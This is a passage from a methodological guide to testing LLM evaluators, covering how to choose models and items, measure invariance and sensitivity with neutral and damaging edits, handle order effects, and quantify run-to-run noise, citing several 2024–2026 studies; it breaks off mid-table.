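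A block can have more than two conditions. The shortened essay that kept its evidence, from the first example, would add one row per evaluator. Blocking can't replace this condition, because removing the evidence also shortens the essay in every block.

### Choosing the evaluators

Simões and Venson picked their models from a public ranking by a fixed rule, which guards against choosing models that suit the hypothesis. When a model qualified for both the quality list and the speed list, they kept it on one and took the next model on the other.

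The rule also produced four pairs of related models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four developers, before DeepSeek V3 was added. Related models may share training data and methods, so the nine models provide less evidence than nine independent ones would. After the renaming, the two GPT-4o models' scores fell by similar amounts, as did the two Gemini models' scores. But the larger Llama and Claude models' scores fell roughly three to four times as far as those of the smaller models in their pairs. A researcher can see such patterns in a set that varies both developer and size, but not in a set of six models from one developer.

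An evaluator is a whole configuration, so several rows of the grid can use the same model. A company that has chosen a model and is deciding between two rubrics can enter the model twice, once with each rubric. The interaction αγ then measures how much the rubric changes the response.

### Choosing the items

Items should cover the range of quality the evaluator will judge in use, and their scores need room to rise and fall. The Java classes met neither requirement well. Scalabrino's classifier gave the originals scores from 64.4 to 93.3, so scores had plenty of room to fall after the renaming but less room to rise after the code smells were repaired. GPT-4o mini's score for *Month* fell by 10.5% when the comments were removed, which is consistent with a drop from 95 to 85. A score that starts at 95 can rise by only five points, so the choice of classes may partly explain why the repairs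 had a small effect.

One remedy is to start from items that people have already rated, sort them into strong, middling and weak, and take the same number from each group. Earlier readability studies used sets of 100 to 200 pieces of code, which are large enough for this. The sorting should not rely on the evaluator's own pretest scores, because some items score high by luck and will tend to score lower the next time, whether or not they are edited.

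Items can also be related to each other. Ten of the twelve Java classes come from three demonstration programs, five of them from SampleTree. Classes from one program probably share an author and a style, so a model's reaction to the fifth SampleTree class adds less information than its reaction to a class from a different program. One class from each of twelve projects would have supported a broader conclusion for the same amount of manual editing.

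### Rules fixed beforehand

A researcher who picks units by hand has many chances to steer the result, often without meaning to. If the evaluator doesn't respond to a change in an essay, for example, the researcher may decide the essay was badly chosen. Researchers can guard against this by writing down, before the first score, which ranking they will use and from which date, which items qualify, how many calls they will make per cell, and what would justify dropping an item or a model.

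The rules should also cover model updates. Work on the Java study ran from October 2024 to March 2025, and when developers updated some of the models during that time, Simões and Venson switched to the new versions. That is reasonable if all of a model's scores come from the same version. If an update arrives after the pretest, the researcher has to finish with the old version or repeat the pretest, because a change in score between versions can't be attributed to the edit.

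Simões and Venson used the models' explanations to improve their prompt before settling on its final wording. Items used to refine a prompt this way should not appear in the study. The prompt may fit them unusually well, which would make the evaluator look more responsive than it is with new items.

### How far the result reaches

Lecture slides by Cantone (2018) distinguish fixed from random effects by how the experimenter selects the values of a factor such as "evaluator". If the experimenter chooses the evaluators deliberately, the model has fixed effects, and α and αγ describe those particular evaluators. If the experimenter draws them at random from a population, the model has random effects, and the study estimates how much that population varies.

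Nine models taken from the top of a ranking are a fixed factor. The study supports the claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores fell after the renaming, given that prompt and those files. The average fall across all nine models was about 26%, but this gives no definite prediction for a tenth model, because a different rule for choosing models would have given a different average. Researchers often treat items as random when they fit a statistical model, even if they picked the items by hand. They then have to argue that the items resemble draws from some wider set, which the calculation can't show.

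Some conclusions don't need a representative sample. If a vendor claims that its evaluator always notices missing evidence, a researcher can refute the claim with three essays on which the evaluator reliably fails to do so, no matter how the researcher found them.

Broader positive conclusions require repetition with different units. Basili, Shull and Lanubile, in *Building Knowledge through Families of Software Studies*, call each decision about the set-up a "choice point" and recommend further studies that make different choices. As a warning, they cite a 1976 experiment with students in teams of three, which compared disciplined programming teams with teams that worked as they pleased. Nobody repeated it, so nobody learned whether the result would hold for experienced developers or larger teams. By contrast, Wang and Barr repeated the Java study with different models, a different prompt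 and different code, and still found a strong response to bad names.

### Order and carryover

When each person in an experiment works under every condition, the order of the conditions can affect the results, and the grid does not show that order. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo, 2016) describes a study in which every developer wrote tests after the code for the first two sets of requirements and before the code for the next six. Any improvement could have come from writing tests first or from practice.

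A crossover design gives different groups different orders:

```
            Period 1    Period 2
Group 1     method A    method B
Group 2     method B    method A
```

If everyone does better in the second period, both methods benefit equally. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) reports that, of 69 experiments in which each participant worked under every condition, 45 (65%) randomised or balanced the order of tasks.

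Changing the order of treatments doesn't remove carryover, which occurs when one treatment still has an effect during the next. A developer who has learned to write tests first may keep thinking about tests after returning to the old method. Medical researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body, but Vegas and colleagues point out that people can't unlearn a technique. In the simple design above, researchers also can't distinguish carryover from other reasons why a method might work better in one period than in the other. Of the 38 papers with crossover experiments that Vegas and colleagues reviewed, only two mentioned carryover, and both confused it with learning or fatigue.

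España and colleagues planned their study so that no student would have to return to the old method after switching to the new one. All students would solve the first problem by the old method. One group would switch to the new method for the second problem, and the other group would switch for the third.

Separate calls largely prevent carryover in LLM evaluators. Simões and Venson give this as their reason for not randomising the order in which they submitted the files. But separate calls don't prevent differences between periods, such as those caused by a provider's update after all the originals have been evaluated.

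Carryover returns when researchers put several essays into one prompt to save money, or when the evaluator is an agent that keeps notes between tasks. Researchers can measure it directly, which is much harder with people. Suppose the edited essay from the first example gets 62 in a new conversation but 55 in one that already contains the original and its score of 80. The seven-point difference is carryover, and it increases the apparent effect of the edit from 18 points to 25. Because every new conversation starts the model in the same state, researchers can test each possible order from scratch, including the original followed by itself, which shows the effect of repetition alone.

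### What chance can still decide

Even when a researcher picks the evaluators and items by hand, three kinds of randomisation cost almost nothing.

The first thing to arrange is the order of the calls. A script can list every combination of item and version for an evaluator, shuffle the list, send each call once, and then shuffle again for the next round. Each round is a block in time that contains every version. If the provider changes the model after round six of ten, scores may jump between rounds six and seven, but the change affects originals and edited versions alike, so they can still be compared within each round. GPT-4o mini scored an untouched Java file lower in a second batch. Shuffling the calls might have helped explain why, because a change at the provider would have appeared as a shift in scores between rounds instead of a difference between versions.

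When the evaluator sees two versions in one prompt and picks the better one, it may favour whichever comes first. Showing the original first in a random half of the calls balances the effect of order on average. Running every pair in both orders balances it exactly but takes twice as many calls.

Researchers can also randomly assign edits to items. Simões and Venson made 33 edits by hand, two in every class and a third in the nine classes that had code smells. For the same number of edits, they could have used 33 classes, all with code smells to repair, and randomly assigned one type of edit to each. Randomizing separately among strong, middling and weak classes would have spread each type of edit across all three groups. The comparison between edits would then have been a randomized experiment on nearly three times as many classes. Each estimate would have been less precise for a given number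 of classes, because the edits would no longer have been compared within the same class.

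## Making edits that should, and should not, change the judgement

A test of an evaluator needs both edits that change the correct verdict and neutral edits, which change an item's wording or form but not the correct verdict. For example, if the criterion is how well an essay supports its claims, removing the essay's evidence changes the correct verdict.

Programmers who don't know the right output for an input can still check how the output should respond when they alter the input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this software testing method to language models. One of its invariance tests replaced a place name in tweets to airlines, which should not affect how positive the tweets are. Google's commercial sentiment model changed its answer in 20.8% of cases. A directional expectation test added an insult to each tweet, which should not make it more positive, but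 the model rated 34.6% of the tweets noticeably more positive. Neither test needed labelled tweets, because each compared only the model's answers before and after the edit.

### The criterion decides the class

Whether an edit is neutral depends on the criterion. In symbols, let y\*(x, c) be the correct verdict on item x under criterion c. As *A Judge Should Know What Changed* defines it, an edit T is neutral for c if

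y\*(T(x), c) = y\*(x, c).

Rewriting a chatty paragraph in formal prose should change a judgement of its tone, but not of its factual accuracy. A program can't identify which edits should change the judgement by counting changed words. Replacing "some" with "all" can make a justified claim unjustified, while rewording every sentence in a paragraph may leave its claim the same.

Studies differ in how they classify edits that make an answer longer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) counts a longer version with the same facts as neutral. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) appends repeated sentences to an answer and counts the result as worse. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of chatbot answers in which a planning model left out changes of length, because the rubric rewarded depth and a longer answer might deserve a higher score. Each of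 these choices can be right for the criteria used in that test.

Edits to expressed confidence are similarly hard to classify. Hassell and colleagues' standard list treats a change in confidence as neutral if the answer stays the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* counts removing "may" as an edit that should change the verdict, because its criterion is whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. Its researchers first classed adding a hedge as neutral, but withdrew those edits after realising that a hedge changes how strong a claim is.

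### Invariance and sensitivity

An evaluator's invariance, S, is the share of neutral edits that leave its verdict unchanged. Its sensitivity, R, is the share of edits that should change its verdict and do.

```
S = P(verdict on edited item = verdict on original),  neutral edits
R = P(verdict on edited item ≠ verdict on original),  verdict-changing edits
```

The flip rate for neutral edits is 1 − S, and the flip rate for verdict-changing edits is R. When the verdicts are scores, researchers should also check the direction of the change, since an evaluator that raises an essay's score after the evidence is removed has changed its verdict incorrectly.

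Invariance and sensitivity are only informative together, because an evaluator can score perfectly on either one without responding to the quality of the essay. An evaluator that gives every essay 70 has perfect invariance (S = 1) but no sensitivity (R = 0). One that changes its verdict after every edit, whatever the edit does, has perfect sensitivity (R = 1) but no invariance (S = 0).

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for an evaluator much like the second one. The study used 2,400 edited answers, of which 516 had neutral edits and the rest contained errors. In one test, each evaluator saw a correct reference answer and scored the edited answer against it. Llama-3-70B marked down at least 95% of the answers with errors in every category, which made it look like the best evaluator in the study, but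 it also marked down 87% of the answers with neutral edits.

The same study shows that changing the prompt can easily improve one figure while worsening the other. GPT-4-Turbo scored answers with and without a rubric. The table gives the share of edits after which its score changed.

| Edit | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 29% | 4% |
| Errors in long-form writing | 43% | 15% |
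| Factual errors | 46% | 27% |
| Failures to follow instructions | 43% | 20% |
| Reasoning errors | 75% | 67% |

The rubric mostly made scores less likely to change at all, perhaps partly because its prompt used a scale of only 1 to 3, on which small differences disappear. Testing only one kind of edit would therefore mislead a researcher, since the rubric looks better than no rubric on neutral edits and worse on errors. With the rubric, the gap between the flip rate for errors and the neutral flip rate rises from 17 to 23 points for factual errors, from 14 to 16 for instructions, and from 46 to 63 for reasoning. For long-form writing it falls slightly, from 14 to 11.

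That subtraction, R − (1 − S), equals S + R − 1. It gives zero for an evaluator that never changes its verdict, for one that always does, and for any other whose flips are equally frequent after both classes of edit. Because this number identifies both extremes, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* goes too far in arguing that no single number can separate a valid evaluator from a broken one. A plain average of S and R is less useful, as it gives both extremes 0.5. But a single number doesn't show which kind of error an evaluator makes. An evaluator with S = 0.99 and R = 0.27 gets the same 0.26 as one with S = 0.60 and R = 0.66. The first misses most damage, and the second changes its verdict after 40% of the edits that should not affect it. Which is worse depends on the use, so researchers should report both S and R.

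### A study of overstated claims

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures S and R for seven evaluators that judge whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. It claims to be the first to measure sensitivity in evaluators, overlooking the work of Doddapaneni and colleagues two years earlier, but it controls the edits more tightly than they did.

The edits that should change the judgement overstate either the scope or the strength of a claim. Scope is the range of cases the claim covers, and strength is how firmly it is made for those cases. For example, if a sentence says that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin, changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" widens the scope, and changing "may improve" to "improves" raises the strength. Neutral edits should not change the judgement. The study used four types of scope edit, three types of strength edit and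 five types of neutral edit.

Models from one family wrote the edits, models from a second family checked them, and the evaluators came from other families. If one model had done all three jobs, an overstatement it couldn't recognise might have passed the check and gone unnoticed in the scoring too.

Three paid human annotators made the most important decision, which was whether an edit really changed the correct verdict. Each labelled all 478 pairs of sentences that had passed the model's checks. They saw the two sentences in random order along with the evidence, and didn't know which one had been edited or why. They decided whether one sentence claimed more than the evidence supported, and if so which. Before collecting any labels, the researchers decided to exclude any type of edit on which pairs of annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. Overall agreement was 85.2%. A majority of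 annotators confirmed the intended direction for 246 of the 288 overstatements, and 96 of the 190 neutral edits remained after the exclusions.

### Comparing evaluators at matched invariance

To count flips, a researcher has to convert scores into verdicts, and the choice of cutoff affects the result. The invented figures below show results for two evaluators under two cutoffs, where a verdict counts as changed if the score differs by at least one point or by at least three.

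| Smallest difference that counts | A: S | A: R | B: S | B: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 3 points | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

With a one-point cutoff, evaluator A has a sensitivity of 0.60 and evaluator B has 0.45, but A's verdict also changes after a fifth of the neutral edits. If the researcher raises A's cutoff until its invariance matches B's 0.95, A's sensitivity falls to 0.30, which makes B the better evaluator. Doctors compare two diagnostic tests at the same rate of false alarms for the same reason.

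The seven evaluators in the study therefore gave grades, and the researchers chose a cutoff for each at which invariance (S) was at least 0.90. This matched the evaluators only approximately, with S ranging from 0.906 to 0.979, because some evaluators' grades clustered on a few values and left few usable cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, with S at 0.917. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, 0.093, with S at 0.979, and its stricter cutoff may explain part of the difference.

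On average, the evaluators changed their verdicts after 5.5% of neutral edits (S = 0.945) and 31.9% of overstatements (R = 0.319), so they responded to overstatement but missed about two cases in three. All seven were small or inexpensive models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the best evaluators of late 2026 may do much better. The items covered four domains, but the paper doesn't name them or give results for each, so readers can't tell whether the pattern holds in all four.

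The next table gives the flip rates by type of edit, averaged over the seven evaluators, and the number of items the annotators confirmed.

| Edit | Confirmed items | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | | |
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | 31 of 32 | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | 25 of 25 | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general property | 26 of 45 | 35.8% |
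| Wider population | 34 of 42 | 29.9% |
| **Strength** | | |
| Conditions removed | 33 of 35 | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | 49 of 51 | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | 48 of 58 | 21.0% |
| **Neutral** | | |
| Clauses reordered | 22 of 23 | 8.4% |
| More formal register | 54 of 55 | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | 20 of 20 | 2.9% |

Average sensitivity was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a gap of 0.121. All seven evaluators were more sensitive to scope, though the gap ranged from 0.222 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a negligible 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Resampling the original sentences gave a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189 for the average gap. Before measuring anything, the researchers predicted a gap of 0.33 and said they would treat one below 0.10 as a refutation. The observed gap is about a third of what they predicted and only slightly above the 0.10 threshold.

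Scope and strength also overlap. Evaluators responded to removed conditions, a strength edit, more often than to two of the four scope edits. After seeing the results, the researchers tried another grouping, which separated edits to an explicit statement of scope from edits to words expressing modality or degree. It accounted for 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for the original grouping, but seven edit types are too few to show which grouping is better. The rates for individual edit types are more useful in practice. For example, they suggest that these evaluators will overlook most deleted hedges when checking summaries of research.

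(The abstract also says that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a prompt demands accuracy. The body of the paper states that this experiment has not been run.)

### How to make an edit

The researcher first writes a definition of the construct that is detailed enough to settle borderline cases. For the essay about closing a town centre to cars, for example, the researcher has to decide whether an anecdote counts as evidence and whether a quotation from the fire service does.

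The overstatement study excluded one of its neutral edits, elaboration, because agreement on it was only 40.4%. Elaboration added a phrase that described something the sentence already named. For instance, "aerosols" became "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". The annotators disagreed because the written instructions didn't cover such phrases. In one batch of 46 items from the two edits that added length, one annotator said that 32 had changed the claim, which was a reasonable reading, while the other two almost never said this. The researchers later added a rule to the instructions but didn't apply it to the labels they already had.

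The edit should be the smallest one that changes the construct. The study's instructions allowed the editing model one change of the requested type and at most a 10% change in length. If an edit had both widened a claim's scope and removed a hedge, nobody could have told which change an evaluator responded to. In the essay, the smallest edit deletes the traffic counts and leaves everything else unchanged, including the claim they supported.

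The next step is to check the edits for side effects. A program can compare lengths, numbers and names, and search for forbidden phrases. A second model can check properties that are harder to specify. In the overstatement study, it checked whether the two sentences stated the same facts in the same register, and whether only the requested element had changed. If a side effect is unavoidable, such as the essay becoming shorter, the comparison group needs an edit with the same side effect, such as a paraphrase that changes as many words.

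Neutral edits need these checks just as much. The editing model had to lengthen some sentences without changing their claims, and it did so by adding phrases such as "as is well known" and "in practice". Calling a finding well known adds a claim that wasn't in the evidence, even though the phrase sounds like filler. In the first batch of 46 edits, 67.4% changed the claim, according to a majority of annotators. If these edits had stayed in, an evaluator that correctly responded to them would have looked unstable. The researchers rewrote the model's instructions three times without success. A program that rejected any sentence containing a phrase from a fixed list reduced the share to 10.9%.

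Even so, agreement on this padding edit was only 68.9%, and the researchers excluded the edit along with elaboration. Both edits added length, which the researchers had included because earlier studies found that it influenced evaluators. They had noted that a set of neutral edits without it would make evaluators look better than they are. The published invariance figure, an S of 0.945, covers only formatting, register and clause order, so it is probably too high for neutral edits in general.

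### Why people should confirm the direction

After the automatic checks, people compare the two versions without knowing which is the original. Annotators in the overstatement study also had to quote the words that went beyond the evidence, which made their disagreements easy to inspect. The researchers measured agreement as a percentage because kappa misleads when nearly every answer is the same. On changes of register, annotators agreed 97.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.324.

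High agreement doesn't mean that an edit worked. The least successful one restated a single observation as a general property, for instance by changing "was" to "is". Annotators agreed on it 85.2% of the time, but what they often agreed on was that the claim hadn't changed, and only 26 of the 45 items survived. If the researchers had kept the other 19, and the evaluators' verdicts on them had flipped at the neutral rate of 5.5%, the flip rate for this edit would have been

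(26 × 0.358 + 19 × 0.055) / 45 = 0.23

instead of 0.358. A third of the apparent sensitivity would have vanished because of faulty edits, and readers would have blamed the evaluators.

A model is a poor substitute for people when checking these edits. In an early version of the study, an overstatement was kept only if a model confirmed that the edit had strengthened the claim. The model rejected all 12 strength edits it checked, each time identifying the change but classing it as unimportant. Keeping that rule would have left only the overstatements that models detect easily, which would have made every evaluator look better.

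KC relies on its edits to make answers worse, and nobody checks that they do. The five edits shorten an answer, shuffle its sentences, alter its numbers, remove names or repeat sentences. In each of four languages, the test applied these edits to ten answers at two levels of severity and presented each pair of answers in two orders. That makes 200 calls per language, which is the number KC reports, so it seems that no edit was thrown out. But an answer without digits has no numbers to alter, and the edit that removes names looks for capitalised words, which Hindi and Arabic scripts don't have. Some of the evaluator's apparent mistakes may therefore be choices between two identical answers.

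Human review can also make faulty edits usable. Doddapaneni and colleagues had graduate students compare each damaged answer with its original and sort it as valid, invalid or neutral. An edit that was meant to damage an answer but did no harm was added to the neutral edits. Dev and colleagues found that the need for review varied with the task. Reviewers accepted the edits to short answers and essays unchanged. But when a model tried to make records of an AI agent's work violate a rubric, people had to correct 14 of the 16 records, mainly because the model's safety training interfered.

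The last step is to report how many edits failed, at which stage and of which type. In the overstatement study, the automatic checks discarded 24.2% of the generated pairs, mostly because the length had changed too much. The researchers recorded the reason for each rejection but not the type of edit, which would have shown whether strength edits failed more often than scope edits. If they did, part of the gap between the two types could come from the stricter filtering of strength edits.

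### Damage in graded amounts

A single edit shows whether an evaluator responds, but not how much damage is needed before it does. Instead of removing all the evidence from the essay, a researcher can make four versions that lack one, two, three and four pieces of it. The score should fall as more evidence is removed. An evaluator whose score drops only in the last version could still catch an essay with no evidence, but could not tell a well-supported essay from a thinly supported one.

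Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, turned this expectation into a statistical test. They chose a series of noise levels from mild to severe, ran GPT-5-mini five times at each level, and fitted a straight line:

```
performance = β0 + β1 × noise level + error
```

If β1 was negative and statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, they called the task sensitive to noise. They suggest running this check before using a model as a judge, because a model whose performance doesn't drop when its input gets much worse may not be using the input properly.

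In the text tests, the model had to identify the sentiment of reviews and financial news from four collections. The noise deleted words, swapped letters and added typing errors. Accuracy fell significantly on all four collections. The slope was −0.21 for IMDB film reviews and −0.42 for SST-2, meaning losses of 21 and 42 percentage points as severity rises from 0 to 1. The losses aren't directly comparable across collections, because guessing gets half the answers right when there are two labels but only a fifth when there are five.

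For tables of numbers, Khomiakov and Frellsen added random noise in proportion to how much each column normally varies. The model did significantly worse on only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks. They suggest that it may have relied on shortcuts or memorised data. A simpler possibility is that it did little better than guessing on some tasks even without noise, so the noise could hardly lower its accuracy. Median accuracy on clean data was lower for the tasks where noise had no significant effect (61.8%, against 69.1% for the others), but the 95% interval for the difference, −3.6 to 18.6 points, includes zero. The noise may also have fallen on columns that had little to do with the answer.

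The study measures accuracy against known labels, while an essay evaluator scores quality. The method can still be used if the score replaces accuracy, but someone then has to confirm that each version is worse than the one before. Random typing errors increase by design, but removing the fourth piece of evidence from an essay may not make it worse, since that piece may add nothing to the first three. Side effects also grow with the damage, so each level needs its own comparison version.

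Fitting a straight line can also hide a wrong response. Suppose an essay's scores at five rising levels of damage are 80, 60, 50, 60 and 65. The fitted slope is −3 points per level, which looks right, but the scores rose with each of the last two increases in damage. Khomiakov and Frellsen acknowledge that a negative slope doesn't prove a steady decline. Plotting the scores and comparing neighbouring levels would reveal the problem.

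### Software that automates the work

Two free tools automate much of this work. One, Judge Reliability Harness, from the research organisation RAND, generates answers that should receive the opposite verdict, along with neutral edits to layout, wording and length. It can also write new items for each level of a scoring scale, alter records of an agent's work, and submit unedited items repeatedly. A model checks most of the edits, and a person can accept, correct or reject each one.

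Dev and colleagues tried this method on four evaluators, with ten to sixteen items per test. When an answer should have received the opposite verdict, the evaluators gave the expected one 50% of the time on one set of safety questions and 63% on another. These figures are rough because there were so few items. The results for student essays don't support the researchers' conclusion that changes in layout do more harm than changes in meaning. The evaluators matched the expected score for 35% to 52.5% of essays after layout edits and for 37.5% of unedited essays, so most of the apparent failures were present before the layout changed.

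MAWILE, from Megagon Labs, avoids that mistake by comparing the verdict on each edited item with repeated verdicts on the original. A planning model proposes edits from a list of 16 neutral and 7 damaging types, and the user can change the plan. The tool then generates the edits, has another model check them, runs the evaluator and reports the flip rate for each type. It can also edit the evaluator's own prompt and rubric. In one test on chatbot answers, reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts, compared with 4.0% when nothing was edited.

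Hassell and colleagues also had evaluators mark solutions to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 98% of the unedited solutions correctly. When the model Kimi K3 had written damaging edits, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict in 67.6% of cases, compared with only 48.6% when Qwen 3.8 Max had written the same types of edit. The evaluator was the same, so most of that difference probably comes from the quality of the edits. Only a model had checked the edits, so a solution that was still marked "correct" may have contained an error that the evaluator missed, or no error at all.

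## Taking the pretest and measuring the evaluator's noise

Once the edits are ready, the evaluator scores the unedited items. These first scores show whether an edited essay that gets 62 has lost eighteen points or gained two. If the study compares separate batches, such as two teachers' essays, the pretest also shows whether they started at the same level, which the two classes at Annapolis did not. Scoring each unedited item several times measures how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

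### Scores with no room to move

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so near the top of the scale that they can hardly rise, and a floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro rated ten models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, from 1 to 10 and gave an average of 9.58. Scores this high can also hide damage, because an answer that more than earned a 10 can get worse and still receive a 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64, so the same items can be too easy for one evaluator and suit another. The remedy is to add weaker items or use a scale with more distinctions near the top, and then repeat the pretest.

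Bunched scores also distort flip rates. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked five LLMs to assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency, using descriptions drawn from hospital records. They prepared 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Flash gave the two versions different levels in 11.7% of pairs. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate was 11.6%, which looks like no change. But with that prompt the model put 93% of patients in the most urgent level. Two patients picked at random would then get different levels about

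2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 13%

of the time. The model's verdicts on two versions of one patient therefore agreed hardly more often than its verdicts on two unrelated patients would have.

### Fixing the configuration and checking the output

Before the pretest, the researcher records the whole configuration and stops changing it. A short trial on items outside the study should come first, because it often exposes answers that the parser can't read. In one of Ayyagari's trials, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable because the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. When Ayyagari made the models answer in a fixed format, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid.

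Leaving out unreadable answers can bias a result. If the evaluator writes longer criticism of essays without evidence, the length limit will cut off more of their scores, and the remaining scores will come from the milder responses. Usami and colleagues set a limit of 1% invalid output in advance and excluded any configuration that exceeded it. One model wrapped 211 of its 612 answers in formatting marks that the parser rejected. The researchers could have stripped the marks and kept the answers, but that would have changed the parser, and so the configuration, after they had seen the output.

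The service that hosts the model is also part of the configuration. In a follow-up, Young and Matthews changed only the patient's gender or only the name, which should change fewer verdicts than changing both. Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate instead rose from 11.7% for the full swap to 19.2% for gender alone and 18.5% for name alone. The researchers had scored the original descriptions through one hosting service and the new versions through another, which may explain much of the rise. They used a single service for DeepSeek-V3.1, and its flip rates were 11.0% and 9.9% for the smaller edits and 12.0% for the full swap.

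### Why identical calls give different answers

At temperatures above zero, a model picks each word partly at random, so an evaluator's scores are expected to vary somewhat between runs. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI models graded the same 23 students' homework five times. GPT-4.1, which can run at zero, gave 65.2% of students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than one point. GPT-5, which has a minimum temperature of 1 in that setting, gave the same total to only 13.0% of students, and one student's total varied by five points. The models also differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

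At temperature zero, the model picks no word at random, so identical calls ought to match. They often don't, because computers round the results of arithmetic. On an ordinary computer,

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

The order of addition affects the last digit. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and that batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, notes that the calculation can be repeatable for any given batch. The variation comes from the other requests that arrive at the same time, which the user can't see or control.

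Such tiny differences usually have no effect. They matter when two candidate words are almost equally probable, because a change in the last digit can then reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the differences and found them negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Once one word changes, the rest of the text can change too, so an evaluator that writes an explanation before scoring may reach a different score.

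### How much evaluators vary

Ayyagari ran four evaluators ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version fixed. In two of the tests, the evaluator compared a model's answer with a standard answer and named the better one or declared a tie. The table gives the chance that two runs disagreed about the same comparison.

| Evaluator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
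| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

All four ran on the same cloud platform, so a researcher can't apply one model's noise figure to another. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports a similar range for leading models, 2% to 9%, from repeating calls or inserting a meaningless random string.

The noise is spread unevenly across comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Ayyagari thinks these are mostly close calls, though ambiguous questions could also cause disagreement. Researchers who study close calls, for example by making very small edits to borderline essays, should expect noise nearer 40% than the overall average of 5%.

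An evaluator's average error can stay stable while its scores for single items change. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 physics answers at three temperatures. The average marking error barely moved, ranging from 0.185 to 0.197 when the model had no solution to consult, and the paper concludes that temperature adds no meaningful variance. But some marks could have improved while others got worse by the same amount. Anyone comparing an essay with its edited version needs to know how much the individual marks changed.

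### What identical scores leave open

Ten identical scores are weak evidence of stability, as two unedited files in the Java study showed. If an evaluator gives an essay 80 in 90% of calls and 75 in the rest, the chance that ten calls all return 80 is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. More generally, when *n* independent calls give the same score, the 95% upper limit for the chance that another call differs is

```
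1 − 0.05^(1/n)

 3 calls:   63%
10 calls:   26%
```

Repeating calls over many items gives a good estimate of the average noise, but says little about any one item.

The calls may not be independent either. Some services cache an answer and return it when the same request is repeated, which makes an evaluator look perfectly stable. Ayyagari did not prevent this and therefore treats the rates in the table as minimums. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched off caching and had 16 evaluators judge each item three to five times at temperature zero. Test-retest reliability, which equals 1 when an evaluator always agrees with itself, averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set.

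The most repeatable evaluator was Qwen 3 8B, with a reliability of 0.992. It was also the most biased toward one position. Norman and colleagues showed it each pair of answers in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but the share of wins was off by 0.192. An evaluator that always picks the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. One that rounds every score to the nearest ten would also look stable, because rounding hides both small fluctuations in the scores and the effects of small changes in the essay.

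### Two copies of the same answer

Usami and colleagues test for noise by giving an evaluator two identical answers and asking which is better. The only correct verdict is a tie. They call any other verdict "dark current", after the current that flows in a light sensor when there is no light. This test can detect errors that repeating a call would miss, because an evaluator that always picks the first answer is consistent across calls but fails the test.

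Their main study used 102 questions from a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, that they had not used before, with 17 from each of six groups, including mathematics, safety and precise instruction following. For each question, the evaluator compared the answer the benchmark labels as better with an exact copy of that answer. It also compared the better answer with an answer of similar length labelled as worse. The identical pairs measured noise, and the pairs with a worse answer were a positive control, a case in which the evaluator should respond.

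Two Qwen models compared the answers under two prompts. The neutral prompt asked for the better answer, and the strict prompt allowed a choice only if one answer had a material advantage. The researchers randomized the whole schedule before the first call and spread the calls over twelve blocks of time. They put each question's two tests in different blocks and balanced the prompts and the order of the answers.

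A configuration counted as useful only if the lower limit of its estimated rate of choosing the labelled answer was at least 75%. Ties, wrong choices and unreadable answers counted as failures.

| Model and prompt | Preferred one duplicate | Chose labelled answer | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
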